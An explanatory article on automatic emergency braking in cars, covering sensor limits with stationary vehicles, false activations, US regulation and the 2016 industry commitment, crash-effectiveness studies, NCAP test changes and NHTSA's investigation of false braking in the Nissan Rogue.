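# Automatic emergency braking: the US and European standards, and the investigations of cars that braked for nothing or failed to stop for stationary vehicles

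## How automatic emergency braking works, and why stationary vehicles are hard to detect

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a vehicle's brakes when its sensors predict a crash and the driver has not reacted, or adds force when the driver brakes too gently. It is aimed mainly at rear-end collisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, will require AEB on new cars and light trucks under its rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The rule puts the number of police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019 at nearly 2.2 million, with 1,798 deaths and 574,000 injuries. It also cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, that AEB cuts front-to-rear crashes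 by half.

An AEB system can fail in two ways. It can miss a real threat, typically a vehicle stopped in the lane, and let the car drive into it at speed. It can also brake hard when there is no threat, which risks a collision from behind. Engineers call this a false activation or false positive. Drivers call it phantom braking, a looser term that covers any unexpected braking without a visible cause, whichever system in the car produced it. US investigators have opened cases over both faults. Fixing one often makes the other worse, because cars need distance to stop and real emergencies are rare.

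### From the sensors to the brakes

Most cars with AEB have a camera behind the windscreen and a radar unit behind the front bumper. The radar sends out radio waves and times their echo to measure the distance to an object. It also measures how fast the gap is closing from the shift in the echo's frequency, known as the Doppler effect. Radar works in the dark, but it gives only a poor idea of an object's shape and height. Software can recognise a car, a person or a lane line in the camera's picture, but the camera needs light and can only estimate distance indirectly. Engineers combine the data from both sensors, a technique called sensor fusion, so that one can confirm what the other has detected.

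The software then runs a chain of steps many times a second. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* describes a deliberately simple AEB system that Betschinske and Peters (2025) built at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Its first stage detects road users inside a field of view 60 degrees wide and 200 metres deep. The second predicts where the car and each road user will be over the next five seconds from their current position, heading, speed and acceleration. The third checks whether the predicted paths touch. If they do, it computes the time to collision, which is the gap to the object divided by the closing speed. If the predicted collision persists for more than 0.3 seconds, the fourth stage brakes partially when the time to collision is below 1.6 seconds and with full force when it is below 0.6 seconds.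 Betschinske and Peters based both thresholds on PreSafe, an early commercial system launched in 2009.

The Darmstadt model took exact positions from drone recordings of traffic. A production car works from noisy signals, so its software first combines separate detections into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and speed, and assigns the track a level of confidence. Before the car brakes, forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver with a sound and a light. The car can then brake on its own if the driver does nothing, which NHTSA's rule calls crash imminent braking, or add braking force if the driver brakes too weakly, which the rule calls dynamic brake support.

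A car can require more evidence to brake than to sound a warning, because a needless emergency stop on a highway can cause a crash, while a needless warning does little harm. The US accident investigation body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined two Ford cars for *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Their warning could sound when radar alone detected a moving object, but AEB required both camera and radar, and a high level of confidence.

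### How early the brakes must act

Two formulas give the minimum notice that a stopped vehicle demands. A car that travels at speed v and decelerates at a constant rate a comes to rest in a distance of

d = v² / 2a

Because the target stands still, the closing speed is the car's own speed. Dividing the distance by v therefore gives the time to collision at the last moment when full braking can still prevent contact:

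t = v / 2a

Stopping takes twice as long because the car is slowing down. The table applies both formulas to a deceleration of 0.8 g (about 7.85 m/s²), which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Time to collision when braking must start | Both figures with a delay of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 8 m | 0.7 s | 14 m, 1.2 s |
| 62 mph (27.7 m/s) | 49 m | 1.8 s | 63 m, 2.3 s |
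| 90 mph (40.2 m/s) | 103 m | 2.6 s | 123 m, 3.1 s |

The half second in the last column is an illustrative allowance for the time the software needs to confirm the object and the brakes need to build up pressure. At 62 mph the car covers 14 metres in that time without slowing. Wet roads lengthen the stopping distance. At 0.5 g, and with no delay, a car needs 78 metres to stop from 62 mph.

With the 2009 threshold for full braking, 0.6 seconds before impact, a car avoids contact only below about 21 mph. At 62 mph, a car that brakes this late, without any partial braking beforehand, still strikes the obstacle at about 50 mph. Systems had improved by 2018, but *Vision Zero*, a proposal from the camera supplier Mobileye (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), reported that all carmakers' systems still began to brake two seconds or less before impact. According to the paper, AEB avoided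 collisions at fairly low speeds and made those at higher speeds somewhat less severe.

Designers have a reason to delay automatic braking, because a driver can still steer around a stopped car after it is too late to brake to a stop behind it. A car that accelerates sideways at 0.5 g moves two metres in about 0.9 seconds, whatever its forward speed, but at 62 mph the brakes must be applied at least 1.8 seconds before the car would hit the one ahead. The interval between those two points grows with speed. During it, an attentive driver may be about to change lanes and an inattentive one about to crash, and the forward sensors may register exactly the same thing in both cases.

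### Why standing vehicles are hard to detect

A car closes on a stopped vehicle faster than on one moving in the same direction, yet stopped vehicles are the hardest targets for radar to single out. The software calculates an object's speed over the ground by correcting the Doppler reading for the car's own motion. This makes a moving lorry easy to distinguish, but a stopped lorry has a ground speed of zero, as do bridges, sign gantries, guard rails, drain covers and parked cars. On most roads, the majority of radar echoes come from stationary objects, and very few of those objects are in the car's lane.

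At long range, radar often cannot locate objects precisely enough to distinguish the lorry from other stationary objects by position. An error of one degree in the horizontal angle displaces an object 100 metres away by about 1.75 metres, roughly half the width of a lane, and on a bend the software must also predict where the lane goes. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) describes how hard it also is to tell from radar data whether a vehicle can pass under a bridge or sign gantry or is heading for an obstacle. According to the paper, needless braking can also occur because guard rails and other roadside structures return so many echoes that software mistakes them for stationary road users, or because the signal bounces off another surface on its way to or from an object (multipath propagation) and produces a false detection. One remedy the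 paper considers is to trace the edge of the road from the guard rails and ignore everything beyond them, which removes clutter beside the road but not above it.

A blunter remedy is to discount any object that the sensors have never registered as moving. The system still treats a car as a target if the radar tracked it braking to a halt, but not if the car was already stopped when it came into range. According to the NTSB, this is how "stationary" is defined for Ford's cruise control. The system ignores stationary vehicles altogether from 62 mph according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), or above 65 mph according to the NTSB. Ford told the NTSB it believed that it weighed false detections consistently with the rest of the industry.

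Because of the filter, the system relies on the camera to confirm a stationary vehicle, but the camera has its own weaknesses. At 100 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide fills only about one degree of the camera's view. At night, the camera depends on the car's headlights and the other vehicle's lights. Low beams light the road for some tens of metres, while the table gives 63 metres as the distance needed at 62 mph. A dark vehicle without working tail lights may show almost no contrast until it is too close to avoid. Traffic can also hide a stopped vehicle. When the car in front swerves around one, the sensors behind first get a clear view of it perhaps two seconds before a collision.

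### Misses against false activations

A designer could make the system brake on weaker evidence and catch more of these vehicles, but it would also brake for nothing more often, and it assesses the scene so many times that even a tiny error rate matters. In a car that covers 12,000 miles a year at an average of 30 mph, a system that assesses the scene 20 times a second makes 28.8 million assessments over 400 hours of driving. If one assessment in a billion wrongly triggered the brakes, the average owner would wait about 35 years for a false activation, but a million such cars would produce about 28,800 a year, or nearly 80 a day. If a more sensitive setting raised the error rate to one in 100 million, the same fleet would brake for nothing 288,000 times a year. These figures show only the scale of the problem, because successive assessments resemble each other and real errors therefore occur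 in clusters.

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle system has no hardware fault but misreads its surroundings. It counts unintended braking by AEB as such a hazard, and its worked example requires that false braking be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the test distance needed to show that a system meets such a limit. If A is the highest acceptable rate of false braking, and α is the accepted probability that a system worse than A passes by luck, test cars must drive a distance of −ln(α)/A without a false activation. For an illustrative limit of one per million miles and an α of 5 per cent, that is about three million miles. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 12,000 miles a year, a system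 exactly at that limit would still brake falsely 12,000 times a year.

Recent experiments show the trade-off between missed emergencies and false braking. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a camera-based rule in simulated driving. The first version triggered at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 runs without a collision, mostly because of cars parked at the kerb. The software drew a rectangle around each car in the image, and when the camera viewed a car at an angle, the rectangle's lower corners extended past the wheels into the planned path. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a system in which radar locates an obstacle and the camera only confirms it. The system braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three sessions without an emergency. Three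 sessions are too few to estimate a false-braking rate, but according to the paper, a stricter threshold should cut false triggers substantially and cause some misses.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2018 that carmakers had tuned existing systems for an extremely low rate of false positives, or braking for nothing, and accepted a much higher rate of misses. They proposed braking earlier and more gently, so that a mistake would not jolt the driver or surprise the driver behind.

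Better software can both prevent more collisions and reduce needless braking. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, compared several methods at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto on 2,000 accident scenarios and 6,000 harmless but misleading ones. A score of 100 meant avoiding every collision in the first set and losing no speed to needless braking in the second. Li Auto's hand-written rules scored 47.5 and 96.2. A neural network that learned from 100 million unlabelled stretches of driving, with a second network supplying the labels, scored 62.4 and 81.7. After the engineers set aside doubtful human labels and blocked any machine label that signalled danger when the time to collision exceeded ten seconds, the scores rose to 67.8 and 97.7.

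Li Auto installed a version trained on more data in hundreds of thousands of cars. During its first 10 million kilometres, when it logged its decisions without braking, reviewers counted more than 100 correct activations for every false one. That ratio does not give the number of false activations per kilometre, the figure an ISO-type limit requires. With braking enabled, the cars went 35 per cent further between accidents than under the rules alone.

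Any such count also depends on how "false" is defined. Betschinske and Peters find three definitions in the literature: braking that the driver did not expect, braking in a situation that was not critical, and braking when no collision would have happened without it. A sudden stop for a car that was about to turn out of the way is false under the first definition but may well be correct under the second. The count also depends on where the car is driven. When the two researchers ran their simple system on recorded traffic, it never intervened in 35,961 kilometres of highway driving, but 602 kilometres at intersections produced 169 interventions that they could evaluate.

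### Three systems that can brake

AEB is one of up to three systems in a modern car that can slow it without the driver. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a comfort feature that holds a speed and a following gap chosen by the driver. Partial driving automation combines ACC with continuous steering, but the driver must keep watching the road. This is Level 2 on the scale of the standards body SAE International, and examples include Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise. A system that controls either speed or steering, but not both at once, is Level 1. AEB runs in the background whether or not these systems are on, and acts only when a crash is imminent.

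Adaptive cruise control (ACC) and AEB can each brake needlessly or fail to brake. If ACC slows the car sharply under a bridge, the driver will call it phantom braking although AEB never acted. If ACC does not slow for a stopped car, AEB should brake, and if AEB fails too, only the driver can stop the car. NHTSA found that ACC and AEB in Ford's cars use the same combination of camera and radar, so both can miss a vehicle that the sensors fail to classify. Investigators have to establish which system braked, or should have braked, before asking whether it was defective. A driver's complaint seldom shows which system it was, and the car's recorded data may not either.

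### How the United States regulates these systems

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a car's AEB before it goes on sale, whereas in Europe an authority must first grant type approval. The vehicles must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA issues under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The Act requires these standards to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. The AEB standard dates from 2024 and is not yet binding, so NHTSA has so far had to deal with AEB failures under the Act's provisions on defects.

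A vehicle can meet every standard and still have a safety defect. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) restates the Act's test, which is whether a vehicle's design, construction or performance creates an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A manufacturer whose vehicles have such a defect must recall them by notifying the owners and providing a free remedy, sometimes a software update. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so the agency has to weigh how often a fault occurs against how severe the consequences can be. This is difficult for AEB because a system that misses some stopped vehicles may still prevent more crashes than it fails to prevent, and its maker can describe the misses as a known limit of the technology. Those defenses don't apply to a system that brakes on an empty road, although its maker can point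 out that such events are rare.

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) handles these cases in stages, each with its own code.

| Stage | Code | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | DP | Any member of the public may ask NHTSA to open an investigation; the agency grants or denies the request |
| Preliminary evaluation | PE | ODI gathers complaints, crash reports and the manufacturer's answers, then closes the case or upgrades it |
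| Engineering analysis | EA | ODI tests vehicles and analyses the suspected defect in depth; a recall may follow |
| Recall query | RQ | After a recall, ODI examines whether it covered the right vehicles and whether the remedy works |

ODI can open an investigation without a petition, and a manufacturer can recall its vehicles at any stage. Each case number includes the year the case opened, so PE21-020, on Tesla's driver assistance, became EA22-002 in 2022. NHTSA can demand evidence from the manufacturer. In its letter to Tesla about EA22-002, NHTSA (2022) demanded, for each crash on an enclosed list, the speed at impact, the timing of any collision warning, and the timing and speed reduction of any AEB intervention. Failing to answer fully could cost Tesla up to $24,423 per violation per day.

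Since 2021 NHTSA has had a second source of evidence, the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA says that timely notice of such crashes was previously limited and inconsistent between manufacturers. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers Level 2 systems and more highly automated ones that perform the whole driving task. For Level 2, a company must report a crash within five calendar days of learning about it if the system was engaged at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, deployed an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

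The order counts a crash if the reporting company's vehicle contributed to it by braking, even if that vehicle touched nothing. It therefore covers a car that brakes for no reason under Level 2 and causes a serious collision behind it. It does not cover phantom braking that ends without a crash, or any failure of AEB while the driver is in full control or using ACC alone. For those, NHTSA depends largely on complaints from owners. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add near-misses to the order, citing the burden on industry, and described the order as an early-warning mechanism. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how many crashes they report and in how they learn of them, and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

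The NTSB has no power over carmakers or NHTSA. It investigates selected crashes, determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, which it tracks publicly. Its March 2026 report included six new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford. The NTSB (2026) sent the findings to the Secretary of Transportation in a letter on 14 April. The Department, which includes NHTSA, may accept NTSB recommendations, reject them or leave them open for years.

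## The 2016 voluntary commitment by carmakers and the US rating tests

AEB reached nearly all new American cars before any rule required it. NHTSA encouraged buyers to choose the technology through its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which awards stars for crash protection and check marks for driver-assistance features that pass its tests. It added forward collision warning to NCAP in 2011, and in November 2015 it decided to add crash imminent braking and dynamic brake support from model year 2018.

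In September 2015 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) challenged the industry to make AEB standard equipment, and ten manufacturers committed to do so that month. Over the following winter the two organisations met carmakers, their trade associations and Canada's transport department to settle the terms. On 17 March 2016 IIHS (2016) and NHTSA announced that 20 manufacturers had joined. They accounted for more than 99 per cent of the US market.

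### The terms

The manufacturers promised to fit FCW and AEB to at least 95 per cent of the vehicles they made for the US, in two steps. The first covered vehicles with a gross weight (the most they may weigh when loaded) of up to 8,500 lb, in the production year ending on 31 August 2023. The second raised the weight limit to 10,000 lb for the year ending on 31 August 2026, adding heavy pickups and large vans such as the Ford F-250 and the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500. IIHS's original announcement gave the first day of each production year as the deadline, so some accounts date the two goals to 2022 and 2025.

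The warning had to meet part of NCAP's requirements on alert timing. The parties judged the brakes by IIHS's track tests, in which a car approaches a stationary target at 12 mph and at 25 mph. The system had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one test or by at least 5 mph in both.

A car could therefore pass by slowing from 12 mph to 2 mph and doing nothing at 25 mph. It could also pass by slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting the target, which would still remove 64 per cent of the car's kinetic energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. Even a system that braked at full force only 0.6 seconds before impact, as PreSafe did in 2009, would slow a car from 25 mph to about 10 mph and pass easily. The commitment included no test at highway speeds, where braking that late achieves little. It also did not cover pedestrian detection, as IIHS pointed out in *Four automakers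 meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target*, and its performance requirements set no limit on false activations.

### The case for a binding rule

On 13 January 2016, two months before the announcement, the consumer groups Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA for a safety standard requiring FCW, crash imminent braking and dynamic brake support on all light vehicles. NHTSA did not answer within the 120 days allowed by law. On 23 May the groups explained their objections to the commitment in a letter, Consumer Watchdog's *January 12, 2016 Petition Requesting AEB Rulemaking* (2016).

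Their main complaint was that nobody could enforce the promise. A manufacturer could drop it without notice, and one whose system fell short of the agreed performance would have no duty to recall the cars. Under a safety standard, NHTSA would test cars for compliance, and a failure would lead to a mandatory recall. The groups also objected that one vehicle in 20 could go without AEB, that cars with manual gearboxes got two more years, and that models a manufacturer was about to redesign or discontinue could miss the deadline. The commitment also left out dynamic brake support.

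They also thought the performance level was far too low. Honda already sold cars that could stop from 40 mph before reaching a stationary vehicle. The groups argued that a weak target with a distant deadline would remove the incentive to improve and let the slowest manufacturers keep selling marginal systems. They cited reports in NHTSA's files of potentially life-threatening errors in AEB systems already on sale as another reason for a full rulemaking.

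The two sides also disagreed about whether the commitment would save time. NHTSA estimated that it would make AEB standard three years sooner than a regulation could, and IIHS calculated that those three years would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. The groups replied that the first deadline was more than six years away, while the Transportation Secretary, Anthony Foxx, had recently said that rulemaking takes three to four years. Foxx's estimate covered only writing a rule, whereas NHTSA's also included the research beforehand and the years manufacturers then get to comply.

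In November 2016 the petitioners sued NHTSA for not answering their petition, as Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2016) reported. NHTSA denied the petition two months later. Its Federal Register notice (2017) stated that a new standard often takes six to ten years from research to full implementation, and that setting one too early could hold back software that was still changing quickly. The agency expected NCAP, the commitment and the ratings published by IIHS and Consumer Reports to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule. It saw no market failure that would justify regulation, and it gave priority to other work, including AEB for heavy vehicles. It left open the possibility of a later rulemaking.

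Despite earlier fears, manufacturers did not abandon the promise. It is harder to judge whether the promise saved three years. NHTSA adopted a standard only in 2024, with a deadline of September 2029 that it now proposes to move to 2031. The commitment came six years ahead of the 2029 deadline for vehicles up to 8,500 lb, and three years ahead for the heavier ones. But if NHTSA had begun a rule in 2016 and taken six to ten years from the date of the petition, the rule might have taken effect between 2022 and 2026, about when the commitment's deadlines fell, and it could have been stricter.

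### How the manufacturers met the goals

The manufacturers adopted AEB at very different speeds. The table shows how many of the 20 had fitted it to more than 95 per cent of their vehicles up to 8,500 lb.

| Production year ending 31 August | Manufacturers above 95 per cent |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 20 |

Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo were the first to meet the commitment. When IIHS published *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), five of the 20 carmakers still fitted AEB to less than half of their vehicles. Stellantis, the parent of Chrysler and Jeep, went from 43 per cent in 2021 to more than 95 per cent a year later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). The last five to qualify were General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia,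 Maserati and Porsche. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) described how all but Kia had to raise their share sharply in the final year. Such large increases just before the deadline suggest that the commitment changed what the slower companies built, though the early finishers might well have fitted AEB anyway.

The heavier vehicles took another three years. IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026) that the manufacturers had met the last goal. Only five of the 20 sell vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 lb in the US. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had met the goal earlier, and Stellantis met it by fitting AEB to every vehicle it made in that class between September 2025 and August 2026.

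The goal set no separate target for the heavier class. A manufacturer needed AEB on 95 per cent of all its vehicles up to 10,000 lb, so one that sold mostly lighter vehicles could leave it off a large share of its heavy pickups and still comply. For example, a hypothetical company that built 900,000 lighter vehicles, all with AEB, and 100,000 heavier ones could have left it off half of the heavier ones. IIHS reported that Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis had equipped their whole heavier class, but gave no such figure for Ford or General Motors.

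### What AEB does on the road

The 2016 forecast of crashes prevented was based on IIHS research that found systems meeting the required standard cut rear-end crashes by 40 per cent. IIHS later raised its estimate to half for cars with both FCW and AEB. It then projected that the commitment would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, according to Government Fleet's *15 Automakers Now Meet Pledge to Install AEB on New Vehicles*.

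Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police reports from 25 states for 2017 to 2020 to calculate how often pickups rear-ended other vehicles per year of registration. Pickups with AEB did so 43 per cent less often, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. This rate doesn't by itself account for distance travelled, which matters if owners of newer and older pickups drive different distances.

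The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and eleven carmakers pool their data. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the analysis and publishes only combined results, so the studies cannot show whose system works best. Tesla is not a member, and Nissan is a member but supplied no data for the latest studies.

For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine carmakers provided equipment records for 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched them by identification number with police crash reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023. The records do not say how far each vehicle had been driven, so the researchers used a method called quasi-induced exposure. They counted how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead, which AEB should prevent, and compared this with how often cars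 of the same kind were hit from behind, which they assumed AEB does not affect. The second number stands in for time spent in traffic. The estimated reduction is

1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

Cars with AEB struck another vehicle 115,248 times and were struck 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. Cars without it struck another vehicle 467,649 times and were struck 618,350 times, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was therefore 58 per cent lower for cars with AEB, but this overstates the effect because newer cars tend to crash less whether or not they have AEB. The estimated reduction fell to 49 per cent after a statistical model adjusted for model year, vehicle type, the driver's age and sex, weather and other conditions. An earlier PARTS study of 47 million vehicles found a similar result.

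The reduction was 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023. This improvement depends partly on an assumption, because few cars from 2020 onward lack AEB and the researchers had almost nothing to compare the newest ones with. They measured how crash rates had changed among cars without AEB between 2015 and 2019 and assumed the trend continued.

### Injuries, pedestrians and darkness

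In November 2025, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* extended the analysis to injuries. The table gives its main estimates.

| Type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95 per cent confidence interval | Crashes involving equipped vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, all | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% | 115,223 |
| Front-to-rear, at least a suspected minor injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% | 8,375 |
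| Front-to-rear, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% | 1,064 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% | 4,173 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and similar, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% | 1,268 |

AEB thus prevents a larger share of minor-injury crashes than of the most serious ones. PARTS suggests that the most serious crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not designed to handle. The stopping distances in the previous section are consistent with this explanation. The researchers could not estimate the effect on deaths alone because there were too few deaths for a stable result. They plan a separate study with national data on fatal crashes.

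A crash drops out of the serious-injury group if AEB prevents it or slows the car enough that the injuries are minor. The study cannot separate these two effects. Police officers at the scene, not hospitals, assessed the injury levels.

The benefit for pedestrians is much smaller and uncertain. The study compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB, looking at crashes in which the front of a single vehicle hit someone. The people hit included cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some systems may not recognise, so the effect on pedestrians alone could differ from the combined figure. Pedestrian systems in newer models appeared to do better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

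In both studies, AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes less at night, on wet roads, in bad weather and on bends. For pedestrian crashes, the researchers found no difference between day and night and no effect of automatic high beams on unlit roads, but with only about 4,000 crashes involving equipped cars, they could easily have missed either. AEB also seemed less effective on roads with lower speed limits, the opposite of what you would expect from the physics of braking, though police reports rarely record how fast the cars were travelling.

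The reduction was smaller when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a truck other than a pickup, although PARTS warns that these samples were small. It was also smaller when the striking vehicle was heavy. Effectiveness was about 4 per cent higher for each 1,000 lb less of gross weight, even after the researchers left out heavy-duty pickups, whose much worse results could have skewed the estimate. The last vehicles to get AEB under the commitment are therefore among those in which it has worked least well.

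### How far to trust the estimates

The records show whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not whether the driver had since switched it off. If some had, the estimates understate how many crashes AEB prevents when it is on. The estimates are still usable as a measure of the effect of fitting AEB to a whole fleet, because they include the owners who disable it.

Differences between drivers could push the estimates the other way. Careful drivers may be more likely to choose a car with AEB. They would hit the car ahead less often even without it, but other drivers would still run into them, so the method would attribute the difference to AEB. PARTS allowed for age, sex, alcohol and distraction, but had no direct measure of driving style. The problem should shrink as AEB becomes standard and buyers no longer choose it.

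False activations can also distort these results. A car that brakes for nothing and is hit from behind is counted as a struck car, the group the researchers use as their baseline. More such crashes would lower the ratio of striking to struck cars among equipped cars and make AEB look better. The distortion is probably small. If AEB caused 5 per cent more equipped cars to be struck, the true reduction would be about 46 per cent instead of 49, and PARTS cites a separate comparison using actual mileage in support of its method. But because struck cars are the baseline, these studies cannot measure the harm false activations do.

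Police reports also omit many minor crashes, so a collision that AEB reduces to an unreported bump is counted as prevented. None of these problems is likely to fully explain a reduction of nearly half, but they could more easily explain an effect of 8.5 per cent for pedestrians.

### Harder tests

IIHS replaced its original vehicle test in 2024, after the 20 manufacturers had met the first goal. The new test runs at higher speeds and uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets as well as a passenger car. That choice fits the PARTS finding that AEB does worse against motorcycles and trucks. IIHS had introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added runs at night. IIHS wrote in its December 2026 statement that manufacturers had responded to the new vehicle test and that many current models perform far better than the commitment required, but it gave no scores.

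When NHTSA added forward collision warning to NCAP in 2011, about 6 per cent of vehicles had a system that met its criteria, and by 2023 the share was 92 per cent. The share with crash imminent braking that met the criteria rose from under 5 per cent in 2017 to more than 80 per cent of model year 2023 vehicles. The braking tests did not always require a car to avoid a collision. In one, a car travelling at 45 mph approaches another moving at 20 mph, and could pass by slowing enough before impact. Even so, PARTS found that models which failed NCAP's braking tests prevented fewer real crashes than average. The comparison is rough, because models with no recorded test results did better than average.

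In December 2024 NHTSA adopted much stricter tests in *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024). It also added pedestrian AEB to the program, noting that pedestrian deaths had risen by 51 per cent, from 4,901 in 2001 to 7,388 in 2021.

| | 2016 commitment | Updated NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed toward a stopped car, driver does not brake | 25 mph | 50 mph |
| Top speed toward a stopped car, driver brakes | Not tested | 62 mph |
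| Result needed | Cut speed by 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | No contact in any run |
| Pedestrians | Not tested | Separate credit for day and night |
| False activation | Not tested | Braking must stay below 0.25 g in a harmless situation at 50 mph |

The updated AEB assessment has 19 test conditions for crash imminent braking and 17 for dynamic brake support. The targets include stopped cars, a car moving at 12 mph, and one that brakes while the test car follows it. NHTSA starts each series at the lowest speed and makes one run per condition. A car that touches the target once fails the whole assessment. The warning must be both visible and audible, and must come before automatic braking starts.

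In the tests of dynamic brake support, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning. At 62 mph, a car that brakes only when the robot presses the pedal must sound the warning about 2.8 seconds before impact, when the target is about 77 metres away. That is one second more than the minimum needed to brake to a stop. In the hardest test with a moving car ahead, both cars travel at 50 mph, only 12 metres apart, when the one in front brakes at 0.5 g. If the car behind brakes at 0.8 g, it has about 1.3 seconds to reach full braking.

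The false-activation test is much less thorough. The car drives once through a scene that poses no danger, to see whether it brakes hard. A single run can expose a system that always reacts to that scene, but it gives almost no evidence of how often a car will brake for no reason on the road. By the formula in the previous section, establishing that rate can take millions of miles of driving.

NHTSA meant to apply the update from model year 2026. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked for a delay of at least a year. It cited the short notice, the cost of new equipment, unresolved technical questions, and the lack of published NHTSA procedures for related tests of how badly a car's front injures pedestrians. It also argued that pass-or-fail results would not help buyers tell systems apart. In September NHTSA moved the whole update to model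 year 2027, in its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025).

NHTSA accepted the points about cost and uncertainty but rejected the argument that most vehicles should be able to pass at the outset, since NCAP exists to reward performance beyond the legal minimum. It defended its check marks by citing rising pass rates in the older tests. It also wanted the extra year for its own work, including trial runs on 2025 models to find errors in the new procedures. The old tests stayed in place for model year 2026, but a manufacturer whose 2026 cars already met the new AEB requirements could claim credit immediately. Manufacturers base these claims on test results they report themselves, which NHTSA checks selectively.

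## Nissan, Honda and the recalls of faulty emergency braking

By 2018 some owners of the Nissan Rogue, a compact SUV, were complaining that their cars braked at railway crossings and under bridges when nothing was in the way. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2019, and a larger one into Honda's Accord and CR-V in 2022. Both looked into suspected faults in AEB itself, whereas the complaints about Tesla concerned cruise control. Neither investigation appears to have led to a recall, although Mazda, Volvo and Tesla all recalled cars over AEB faults between 2019 and 2021.

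### The Nissan Rogue

Nissan released a software update for the 2017 and 2018 Rogue and the smaller Rogue Sport in mid-2018, and dealers reprogrammed about 35,000 cars without waiting for owners to complain. Early in 2019 Nissan wrote to all registered owners. It explained the terms to dealers in its *2017-2018 Rogue and Rogue Sport Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Update Notification Letter* (2019). The update was for owners whose cars had braked when they should not have, and it was free only during the basic warranty of three years or 36,000 miles. Owners who had complained in time but left without the update, then came back after the warranty ran out, depended on a Nissan manager's goodwill to get it free.

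On 21 March 2019, the Center for Auto Safety, one of the groups that had petitioned for a binding AEB rule in 2016, asked NHTSA to investigate. Its *Petition for Defect Investigation* (2019) cited 87 complaints to the agency. The group argued that Nissan's repair instructions and letters to owners showed it already knew about the problem, and that an update tied to the warranty was not a lasting solution. It also objected that Nissan presented a safety risk as a performance issue.

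NHTSA granted the petition. Its defects office, ODI, had 129 reports of false activation from owners, including three that alleged a collision. Nissan then disclosed 750 complaints, 12 of them alleging a collision. NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) gives a combined total, without duplicates, of 843 complaints, 14 crashes and five injury incidents. The injuries were whiplash, bruising and the like, and nobody had died. On 9 September 2019 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE19-010, to determine how often the fault occurred and why, and whether Nissan's own campaign was adequate.

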